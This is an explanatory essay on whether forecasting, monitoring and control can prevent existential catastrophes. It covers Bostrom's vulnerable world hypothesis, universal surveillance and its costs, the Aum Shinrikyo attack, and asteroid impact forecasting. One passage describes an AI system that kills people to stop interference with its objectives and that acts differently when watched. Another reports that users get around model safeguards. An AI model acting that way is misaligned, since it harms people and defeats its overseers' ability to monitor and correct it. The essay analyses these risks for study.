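# Can comprehensive prediction and monitoring reduce existential risk? Assumptions about forecasting and control

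## What would it take to prevent a catastrophe by foreseeing it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002) to distinguish such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from. He counted even a world war fought with conventional weapons as recoverable. The term "global catastrophe" is broader and covers any disaster that kills a large share of humanity or cripples civilization, whether or not humanity can recover.

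How large a loss counts as a catastrophe is a matter of convention. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets the threshold for the devastation of civilization at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophic risk, at something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, a few hundred times the lower death toll. Success in preventing disasters of the smaller size would be weak evidence about preventing the larger ones.

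Scholars also dispute what makes a catastrophe existential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the heat death of the universe will end humanity anyway, so the catastrophe must be premature extinction. Defining existential catastrophe as a "loss of potential" is more problematic. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's account counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, which puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technical progress in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. The definition matters in practice because governments can justify more intrusion when they say they are preventing a worse outcome, and Cremer and Kemp worry about the idea being used this way.

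People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it first. Engineers revise the rules for bridges after one falls down, for example, but no one would be left to learn from extinction. Backups and recovery plans may restore institutions after a lesser catastrophe, but, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, no rebuilding reverses biological extinction. Foresight is appealing for this reason, but it is difficult because an event that ended humanity would be without precedent, as Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg observe in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Forecasters therefore have no earlier cases on which to test themselves.

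### Prediction, monitoring and control

Prediction here means giving a probability for a future event. Monitoring is the continuous collection of information about the present state of people, materials, machines or the environment in order to detect danger. Control means changing the outcome. Extensive monitoring does not necessarily make accurate prediction possible, and accurate prediction does not necessarily make a catastrophe preventable, though it is easy to assume otherwise.

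Earthquakes show how much prediction, monitoring and control can differ. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, gives a 60 per cent chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years. That is a prediction in the broad sense, though USGS reserves the word for a statement of date and time, place and magnitude together, and adds that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake in that stricter sense. USGS also monitors earthquakes through its warning system, ShakeAlert, which it says detects an earthquake that has already started and gives people and machines seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking arrives. An alert can also trigger automated actions that protect vital equipment, which gives some control over the damage but none over the earthquake.

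There are three kinds of proposals for averting a global catastrophe. Universal surveillance would watch everyone in real time so that police could intercept an attack. Bostrom thinks civilization would need it if some invention put mass destruction within almost anyone's reach. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes planetary forecasting, which would pool the forecasts of people and AI systems into a public picture of possible futures. Its primary aim is to make the future visible, not to intervene in it. Management by algorithm would also delegate intervention to machines. One example is the proposed "AI Nanny", which would monitor human affairs and hold back dangerous technologies.

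### Where catastrophes come from, and what there would be to see

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks by origin, asking how many people it takes to set off a disaster and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin et al., 2018) instead sorts risks by which critical system breaks, how the damage spreads and why prevention fails. Sorting by origin is more useful for deciding what to monitor.

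A large asteroid is the standard example of a natural hazard, and the easiest case for monitoring. Astronomers can scan for bodies whose orbits cross the Earth's, and observing an asteroid does not change its course. Monitoring is less useful for some other natural hazards, such as gamma-ray bursts, because no signal from a burst could arrive before the burst itself.

Accidents are harder to foresee, because people may lack the knowledge to predict them even when they have enough data. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they had calculated would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the device would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed more. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could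 already observe the bomb fully, so more monitoring would not have corrected their mistake about the physics. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that this calculation was wrong, rather than the wartime calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Before an accident, observers can look only for indirect signs, such as near misses, lax procedures and unchecked assumptions.

A deliberate attack by a few people involves a plan that can be discovered, but the people behind it try to hide it. In March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and sickening more than 6,000, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Preparations for such an attack leave traces in purchases, buildings, complaints and what former members say, but nearly all of these traces also have innocent explanations.

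Conflict between states poses the opposite problem. When a conventional proxy war could turn nuclear, everyone knows which governments to watch, and missiles, troop movements and launches are large enough to observe. But escalation may depend on a decision that a frightened leader has not yet made, and surveillance cannot detect that decision before it is made.

Slow harm by many actors is hardly hidden. Climate change comes from a vast number of small, legal and visible acts. For decades people burned fossil fuels without realizing how this affected the climate, and better observation could have made a difference then. Now the emissions and the warming are well documented. Those who cause the harm lack an agreement to limit it, and there is no culprit for the police to catch.

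The last source is an AI system that acts against its makers' intentions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave the example of an agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. In 2020 they classed this as an "unseen" risk, one whose creators do not know of the harm, because nobody then knew of a learning algorithm that could behave this way. That label is now out of date, since five years later *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* listed sudden loss of control among the dangers for which leading AI developers typically assess their models. Observers can monitor a good deal, including the computing hardware, the training, and the system's behavior in tests and in use. But an AI system, like a conspirator and unlike an asteroid, may act differently because someone is watching.

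A catastrophe can have more than one of these sources. One scenario in *Defence in Depth* is a nuclear war that begins when a faulty early-warning system falsely reports an attack. Here a monitoring system causes a war between states that is also an accident.

### A chain of four links

Whatever the source of the danger, preventing a catastrophe by foreseeing it requires several things to go right in sequence. The danger must fall within what the system monitors. The system must flag it as a danger, or someone reading the output must recognize it as one, early enough to act. The action must then stop it.

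Practitioners in disaster risk reduction already think this way. *Early warning system* (2017), the definition used by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, the spreading of warnings, and preparedness to respond. A failure in any one of them can make the whole system fail. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), published when the office was called UNISDR, contains the same warning.

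Security engineers who guard nuclear sites quantify how likely their defences are to stop an intruder. In a training text, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), John C. Matter defines the effectiveness of a site's defences as the probability that guards interrupt an intruder multiplied by the probability that they then defeat the intruder. Interruption depends on what Matter calls the critical detection point, which is the last sensor on the intruder's route that still leaves the guards enough time to arrive before the intruder finishes. If the guards take five minutes to arrive, an alarm at the outer fence with eight minutes of the intruder's work remaining gives them time to interrupt, but an alarm at the inner door with three minutes remaining is too late, however reliable the sensor.

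The same reasoning extends to all four links. Let *w* be the probability that a danger falls within what the system watches. Let *r* be the probability that the system recognizes it, given that it does; *t* the probability that recognition comes in time, given that it comes; and *s* the probability that the response stops the danger, given all of that. Then

probability of prevention = *w* × *r* × *t* × *s*.

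If each of the four links holds 90 per cent of the time, together they remove about 66 per cent of the risk (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). Making one link perfect raises the total only to 73 per cent. To remove 90 per cent of the risk, each link would have to hold about 97.4 per cent of the time, and to remove 99 per cent, about 99.75 per cent. The product also cannot exceed its smallest factor, so a system that recognizes half of the dangers it watches cannot prevent more than half of them, even if it watches the entire planet.

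The risk that remains after prevention matters more for existential risks than for others, because one failure is enough. A hypothetical danger with a 1 per cent chance of striking each year has a 63 per cent chance of striking within a century. Removing 66 per cent of the yearly risk would lower the figure for the century to 29 per cent, which is a large improvement but still not safe.

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the links are not independent, but each must be conditional on the links before it, and all must refer to the same danger. Matter's slides state this requirement for interruption and neutralization. A guard force that beats clumsy intruders in one exercise, for example, may lose to the skilled ones who got past the sensors in another. Matter also takes the effectiveness of a whole site to be that of its weakest route, since an attacker may well find it. Averaging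 across routes is fair for asteroids, but a system that works 90 per cent of the time on most routes and 20 per cent on one may stop human attackers only 20 per cent of the time.

### Where the chain broke in Tokyo

Aum Shinrikyo shows that some links in the chain can be strong while others are weak. Much of the danger was visible. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, police arrested three of the cult's leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that a chemical weapons plant was being built on that land. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Dummy companies were also making suspicious chemical purchases, which were part of the evidence that the Los Angeles Times (2001) described as "available all along".

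The police failed to recognize the threat. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* recounts that nine months before the Tokyo attack, the cult released sarin in a residential area of the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people, and the police focused on a local resident as their suspect. Takashi Kakimi, who then headed the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency, told The Japan Times (2025) that "we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization". The police did have the power to act, and they raided the cult's headquarters two days after the subway attack.

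More surveillance would have added to evidence that investigators were already failing to read. But such clues look stronger in hindsight. One police officer says that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and that the cult struck because it had learned of a planned raid. A lawyer for the victims says that the police could have prevented it. Settling the matter would also require counting the groups that drew similar complaints and made similar purchases but turned out to be harmless.

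### Layers, and the person in charge

Multiplying probabilities can also work in the defender's favour. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the probability that a catastrophe starts, *g* the probability that it then becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Each factor corresponds to a layer of defence, and a disaster has to get past all three to cause extinction. If each layer lets through one threat in ten, only one in a thousand gets through them all. A monitoring system, by contrast, fails if any one of its links fails.

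Under the two formulas, a monitoring system with four links, each 90 per cent reliable, would multiply *c*, and so *p*, by 0.34 if it works only by preventing catastrophes from starting. Halving both *g* and *e*, through faster response and better means of survival, would multiply *p* by 0.25. Halving them may not be possible, though. Once a large asteroid has hit, for example, very little could keep the catastrophe from becoming global. Because the early gains in each layer tend to be the cheapest, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend dividing a large enough budget among all three.

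Both formulas leave out the operator. Anyone who proposes to watch and steer the world also assumes a fifth condition, that whoever runs the system is trustworthy and stays so. This condition cannot simply be multiplied with the other four. If one of those fails, some of the original risk remains, but an operator who abuses the system adds a new risk. Suppose the original risk over a century is 10 per cent and the system removes 66 per cent of it, or 6.6 percentage points. If building the system also creates more than about a 6.6 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, the world is worse off, because such a tyranny may itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Zhang and colleagues list operators who usurp the "planetary will" among the risks of their own project. People below the top can also betray the system. Six followers of Aum Shinrikyo were serving in the Tokyo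 police, and Kakimi could not rule out that the cult had a tip-off about the raid.

Arithmetic shows what the five assumptions would have to achieve, but not whether they are true. The following questions examine that, starting with the few people who might want to destroy civilization and the surveillance Bostrom thinks would be needed to stop them.

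## Is universal surveillance needed to stop a few people from destroying civilization?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and he attributes this to luck rather than caution. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. If the urn holds a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

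His argument about surveillance builds on this picture in four steps:

1. Continued research may turn up a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that individuals or small groups could devastate civilization with it.
2. In a population of billions, some people would use it, even at the cost of their own lives.
3. Giving up technology, changing people's motives, restricting materials and threatening punishment would not reliably stop them.
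4. States would therefore have to intercept almost every attempt during its preparation, which would mean watching nearly everyone in every country.

He concludes that humanity has a reason to build this capacity, and that the reason grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability of the black ball.

### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

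In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, some of the expelled students guess the reason. If it confiscates glass and batteries, people hide some and overlook more. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious then destroy many cities. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under informers, police raids and on-the-spot execution for possessing banned materials.

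The story shows that humanity escaped this outcome because of a fact of physics that nobody in 1933 had chosen or could have known, though it does not prove that any such weapon exists.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will sooner or later gain capabilities that would very probably devastate civilization, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

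Bostrom defines that condition by three features of the present world. First, states have only a limited capacity for preventive policing, or stopping people before they carry out a harmful act. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states think their vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them too.

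"Devastation", as defined earlier, means the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a long halving of output, which is well short of extinction. Bostrom sets the bar there because he thinks a disaster of that size would be bad enough to justify drastic countermeasures. He also mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, which could be false even if the version about devastation is true.

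The hypothesis covers four types of vulnerability, and watching individuals would help mainly with the type that "easy nukes" illustrates.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about | Would watching individuals prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction | Yes, if police can intercept them in time |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack | Probably not, and stronger domestic control might make it worse |
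| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Rarely needed, unless the damaging acts are hard to observe |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | No, because the people in charge would have approved it |

Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If they could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, it would count, because only one group would have to succeed.

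### Why Bostrom thinks gentler measures would fail

Giving up technology would require stopping invention almost everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Readers who share Cremer and Kemp's objection to defining existential catastrophe this way will find the second point less persuasive, but stopping invention would still be difficult. Bostrom does favour slowing particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, while speeding up protective ones. This delays the danger, but it does not help in the long run if defending against a weapon stays much harder than building it.

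Bostrom thinks changing people's motives is no more promising. He finds it plausible, though he offers no data, that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. That would be over 8,000 people today. He estimates that even halving the residual would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a weapon not yet invented. He treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If the scale starts at one attacker, the probability that *R* attackers are enough is proportional to log *R*, and halving *R* cuts the risk by log 2 / log *R*. For 8,000 people this is about 8 per cent, in the middle of his range.

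Secrecy fails because other scientists can rediscover what one scientist conceals. Restricting materials works when a dangerous project must use a scarce material, machine or supplier, but not when it needs only glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught or killed. Bostrom grants that such measures can help considerably against particular threats, especially in the first years after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories could use it, but he claims that none of them would work against black balls in general.

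### The High-tech Panopticon

That leaves preventive policing. To show how intensive it could become, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human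 overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a state could use the system for other purposes.

Bostrom says that whether surveillance would work depends on how long an attacker needs to deploy the weapon, how observable the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. He finds it plausible that a state that made full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

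These conditions are least likely to hold for the weapons he fears most. If anyone can make a bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, controls on materials are hopeless, and surveillance is the only remedy left on his list. But assembling the bomb might take minutes and look like repairing a lamp. If a pathogen takes five people a year to make, the police have far more to see and more time to act, but the work is also more likely to require equipment or supplies that they could monitor instead. Universal surveillance is therefore most useful between these cases, where the ingredients are common but the work is slow and distinctive, and nobody knows how many black balls are of that kind.

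Bostrom's reasoning about motives can also be used to estimate how reliable the police would have to be. Intercepting half of 8,000 attackers would reduce the risk by about 8 per cent, the same as halving the residual. A system with four necessary steps that each work 90 per cent of the time would stop 66 per cent of the attackers but, on these assumptions, remove only about 12 per cent of the risk. Stopping 99 per cent would leave 80 attackers and about half the risk. Even stopping 99.9 per cent would leave eight attackers and nearly a quarter of the risk. Bostrom does specify "extremely high reliability", and these figures suggest that anything less would achieve little against a weapon that many people could use.

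### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person were to cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not estimate the actual cost. For 8 billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion a year, so his claim holds only if annual world output exceeds $112 trillion.

When the paper appeared in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people and an output of roughly 88 trillion dollars at market exchange rates. The cost would have been about 1.2 per cent of that output. Adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, output was more than 130 trillion dollars and the cost about 0.8 per cent. Growth and inflation have since raised output at market rates to about the level needed for the claim to hold. Neither measure is clearly right, because cameras and chips sell at world prices while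 officers in poor countries earn less than officers in rich ones.

The distribution of the cost matters more to the argument than the small difference between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. In a country that produces 1,000 dollars per person a year, 140 dollars is 14 per cent of output, so richer countries would probably have to pay. The number of officers matters too. At a hypothetical 14,000 dollars a year each, one officer for every 1,000 people would use up a tenth of the budget, and one for every 100 would use up all of it. How many the system needs depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. Bostrom thinks that at 140 dollars the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but that assumes it works as intended.

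### Detention, and a system on standby

States without a fully universal surveillance system might resort to other extreme measures. Bostrom mentions locking people up in advance if some set of unreliable indicators puts the probability that they will try to destroy a city or do something worse above 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, states would detain 99 harmless people for every real attacker. He expects the public would strongly support a ratio of a hundred to one if "easy nukes" had already ruined a few great cities. He describes this as something states might attempt, not as a recommendation, and notes milder versions, such as barring suspects from the necessary equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tag.

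A threshold of 1 per cent also assumes that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the people given that probability would attempt an attack. Police could test this for burglary, but hardly for a kind of attack that nobody has ever attempted.

Bostrom argues for acting early because the Panopticon would take many years to build, and a black ball might appear with far less warning. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or hours to respond. He suggests that states could develop the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance and leave most of it unused until they need it. He concedes that even an unused system makes tyranny more likely, and proposes requiring several independent parties to consent before it can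 operate.

Leaving the system on standby weakens it as a defence, though, because it detects nothing until someone switches it on. Somebody must recognize the discovery as dangerous and activate the system before the first attacker is ready, and in Tokyo people failed to recognize the danger. Unless people are already wearing the tags, governments would also have to distribute billions of them within those few days.

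### What Bostrom does not claim

In April 2019 Bostrom described the freedom tags at a TED conference in Vancouver. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that he had put forward a case for mass government surveillance. In the same article, Bostrom said that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what civilization would need to have a general capacity to survive black balls.

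Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He offers a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, because he considers them well known, and gives no overall verdict. He suggests starting with partial measures such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers.

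Bostrom also doesn't think that surveillance is enough by itself. A government that can see everything inside its borders may still attack its neighbour. He points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda, and thinks better domestic control might make such wars more likely. Preventing them would take a global authority strong enough to restrain states. That authority would also have to deal with any country that refused to watch its citizens, because the pathogen could come from a single unwatched country. Bostrom compares a government that refused out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He adds that his hypothesis would allow the authority to be one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency. He expects surveillance and global governance together to protect humanity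 from most vulnerabilities, though not all.

### Is the world friendly instead?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. Nielsen writes that he implicitly believed this for most of his life and that many technology enthusiasts still take it for granted, but he thinks the last hundred years of science should make people seriously consider that it is wrong.

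One argument that there is no trivially easy way to destroy everything is that somebody or something would have hit on it by now. Nielsen replies that this works only for things that chance would have tried. There are so many ways of arranging matter that random processes have explored almost none of them in the Earth's lifetime, but people who understand the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones, as they did with the atomic bomb. Before anyone understood fission, it would have seemed absurd that two inert pieces of material, each light enough to carry, could flatten a city when brought together quickly. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared that the bomb would never go off.

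Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never see a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium can take its oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a hot enough spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how a civilization could live in a vulnerable world for a long time without suspecting it.

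His figures for nuclear weapons can support either side. He estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion costs on the order of 50,000 dollars at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The main obstacle to building a bomb is the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium, not the energy. This suggests that humanity would have faced "easy nukes" if those materials had been easy to get. It also means that governments could restrict the one city-destroying weapon people have discovered by guarding the materials, without watching everyone.

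Bostrom argues that, on the available evidence, nobody could reasonably be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. This modest claim is hard to deny, but it settles little about surveillance, because the truth could lie well between the two hypotheses. Nielsen himself treats them as the ends of a continuum. In a world between them, some inventions are very dangerous, but measures narrower than universal surveillance are enough to contain them.

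The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a black ball would appear, so it would be true even if one appeared in a thousand years. Someone deciding whether to build a Panopticon today needs the probability that a black ball will appear within the next few decades, that gentler measures will fail against it, and that surveillance will succeed. The probability of all three could be far lower than the probability that the hypothesis is true. A map of which technologies are possible would help, if anyone could draw one before those technologies are invented.

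### Do enough people both want and have the power to do it?

Another objection is that very few people want to cause a global catastrophe, very few are able to, and hardly anyone is in both groups. The historical record supports this. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude that terrorists who wanted to destroy humanity have been far from able to do so, and that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They do not expect terrorists to acquire enough nuclear weapons of their own to threaten humanity, and they consider biotechnology the only existing means of direct attack even plausibly within terrorists' reach.

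Kallenborn and Ackerman think that among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that humanity should die. But an attack that could kill everyone is much harder for one person than for a group, and the members of a group usually have to share a belief that calls for it. The two find three plausible candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, an extreme environmentalism that sides with the biosphere against humanity, and the philosophical view that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end suffering. Groups with such beliefs are rare enough that intelligence agencies can identify and watch them without watching everybody else. Agencies can still miss a group, as the Japanese police missed Aum Shinrikyo, but universal surveillance becomes much harder to replace only if one person could carry out the attack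 alone.

AI may give a few people the ability to destroy civilization. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive tend not to go together. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Amodei worries that AI will break this pattern by guiding a disturbed but otherwise average person through the whole process. He reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

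Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8,000 people have the motive to destroy civilization and that one in 10,000 of them has the ability. The expected number of people with both is 0.8. If AI gave the ability to one in ten of the 8,000, the number would rise to 800.

Amodei thinks the best counterargument, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people who could carry out such an attack may not want to. A plague might infect the person who releases it, cannot easily target only the people the attacker hates, and takes months of patient work. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people could carry one out. But over several years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions. Even several million deaths would fall far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population.

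This is the best available answer to the objection, and it makes the first two steps of Bostrom's argument more plausible than they were in 2019. It gives less support to the claim that only universal surveillance would help. Amodei proposes safeguards on AI models, including software that blocks answers about biological weapons, along with transparency laws, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and better defences against disease. Bostrom also proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone. All of these except the defences against disease work at chokepoints, which are far from secure at present. Amodei notes that some AI companies have no such blocking software and that users can get around the safeguards built into any model. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. But closing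 these gaps would be a far smaller undertaking than putting cameras on 8 billion people, so it makes sense to find out first how much that would achieve.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued that if there is any chance that God exists, the infinite reward of heaven outweighs the finite sacrifice of living piously. In *A Modern Pascal's Wager for Mass Electronic Surveillance*, the philosopher David Danks (2014) finds the same structure in arguments that governments must do whatever is necessary to prevent another terrorist attack. If we treat the loss from an attack as practically infinite, even a tiny probability of one justifies mass surveillance, and nobody has to work out the actual probabilities or costs. Danks objects that the losses are finite, so the probabilities and costs do matter.

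Danks was writing about terrorism, five years before Bostrom's paper, and the charge fits that paper only in part. Bostrom makes the strength of his reason depend on how probable the hypothesis is, rather than arguing that any probability above zero is enough. He also defines devastation in finite terms, so his argument does not resemble a wager on an infinite prize. The smallest economic disaster that meets his definition is the loss of half of world output for about ten years, or five years' worth of output in total. Surveillance at 1 per cent of output costs one year's worth over a century. On a crude calculation that counts only money and ignores growth, a perfect system would be worth buying if the probability of such a disaster in that century were above 20 per cent. For a system that removed half of the risk, the threshold would be 40 per cent. Including the deaths would lower these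 thresholds, perhaps by a lot, and including the loss of privacy and freedom would raise them.

The charge is stronger when people apply the argument to existential risk. If extinction means the loss of every future generation, the stakes are so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution. Large stakes are a good reason to take small probabilities seriously, but only if the probabilities rest on some evidence and the calculation includes what the precaution itself might cause.

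Danks makes a related objection, which he considers more important, that the argument for mass surveillance assumes surveillance makes attacks less likely, much as Pascal assumed that God rewards believers. A God who rewarded doubters would reverse Pascal's conclusion. Danks points out that surveillance could provoke some attacks by causing fear and resentment, or give analysts so many false leads that watching fewer people would catch more attackers. In a note, Bostrom grants that policing or global governance might in theory leave civilization more vulnerable, for example if surveillance gave power to leaders more prone to foolish decisions. Anyone who would build the system because of a small probability of extinction must also count a small probability of permanent tyranny against it.

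## How far ahead can nature and society be forecast?

Any system that prevents disasters by predicting them depends on the future being predictable. With enough sensors, records and computing power, forecasters could predict the paths of asteroids almost as far ahead as they liked. This is much less true of the weather, and for earthquakes, individual lives and wars, extra data has helped less than many people hoped.

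### How astronomers forecast an asteroid

An asteroid's motion depends almost entirely on the gravity of the Sun and planets, which physicists can calculate very precisely. Astronomers around the world measure the asteroid's position against the background stars and send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then computes the orbit that best fits these measurements.

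Every measurement of an asteroid's position is slightly off, so its true orbit could be any of a range of orbits around the best fit. JPL's *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021) describes how the laboratory's software, Sentry-II, samples thousands of random points across this range and searches for orbits that hit the Earth. The impact probability is the share of the range that ends in a collision, weighted by how well each orbit fits the measurements. Sentry-II can detect probabilities as low as a few in 10 million. It also accounts for the Yarkovsky effect, a tiny thrust that a spinning asteroid gets when its sunlit side turns away and gives off heat, which can noticeably shift the orbit over decades.

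The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how such a forecast changes. A survey telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon found a possible collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January the probability passed 1 per cent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the world, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. The asteroid is about 60 metres across, so it could have damaged a city or region but not civilization.

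NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimated probability of impact rose to 2.3 per cent and then, on 18 February, to 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5 per cent a day later, to 0.28 per cent after another night of observations, and soon afterwards to 0.004 per cent.

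It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth to rise and then collapse. The probability is roughly the width of the Earth divided by the length of the stretch of space where the asteroid might be. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if the asteroid could be anywhere along a stretch of 1.27 million kilometres, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the stretch to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If further observations rule out the part of the stretch containing the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. (The lengths are invented, and real calculations don't treat every position as equally likely.) If the probabilities are calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1 per cent will miss, so a miss does not show that the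 forecast was wrong.

More data settled the question, but it was hard to get. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, report that a full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. By then the asteroid had faded so much that astronomers needed some of the largest telescopes on Earth to see it. They also searched old images, because a position from a few weeks earlier can narrow an orbit more than another from the previous night. In 2004, archived images ended a similar scare within days. The estimated probability that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, would hit Earth had reached almost 3 per cent when astronomers found it in images taken three months before its discovery.

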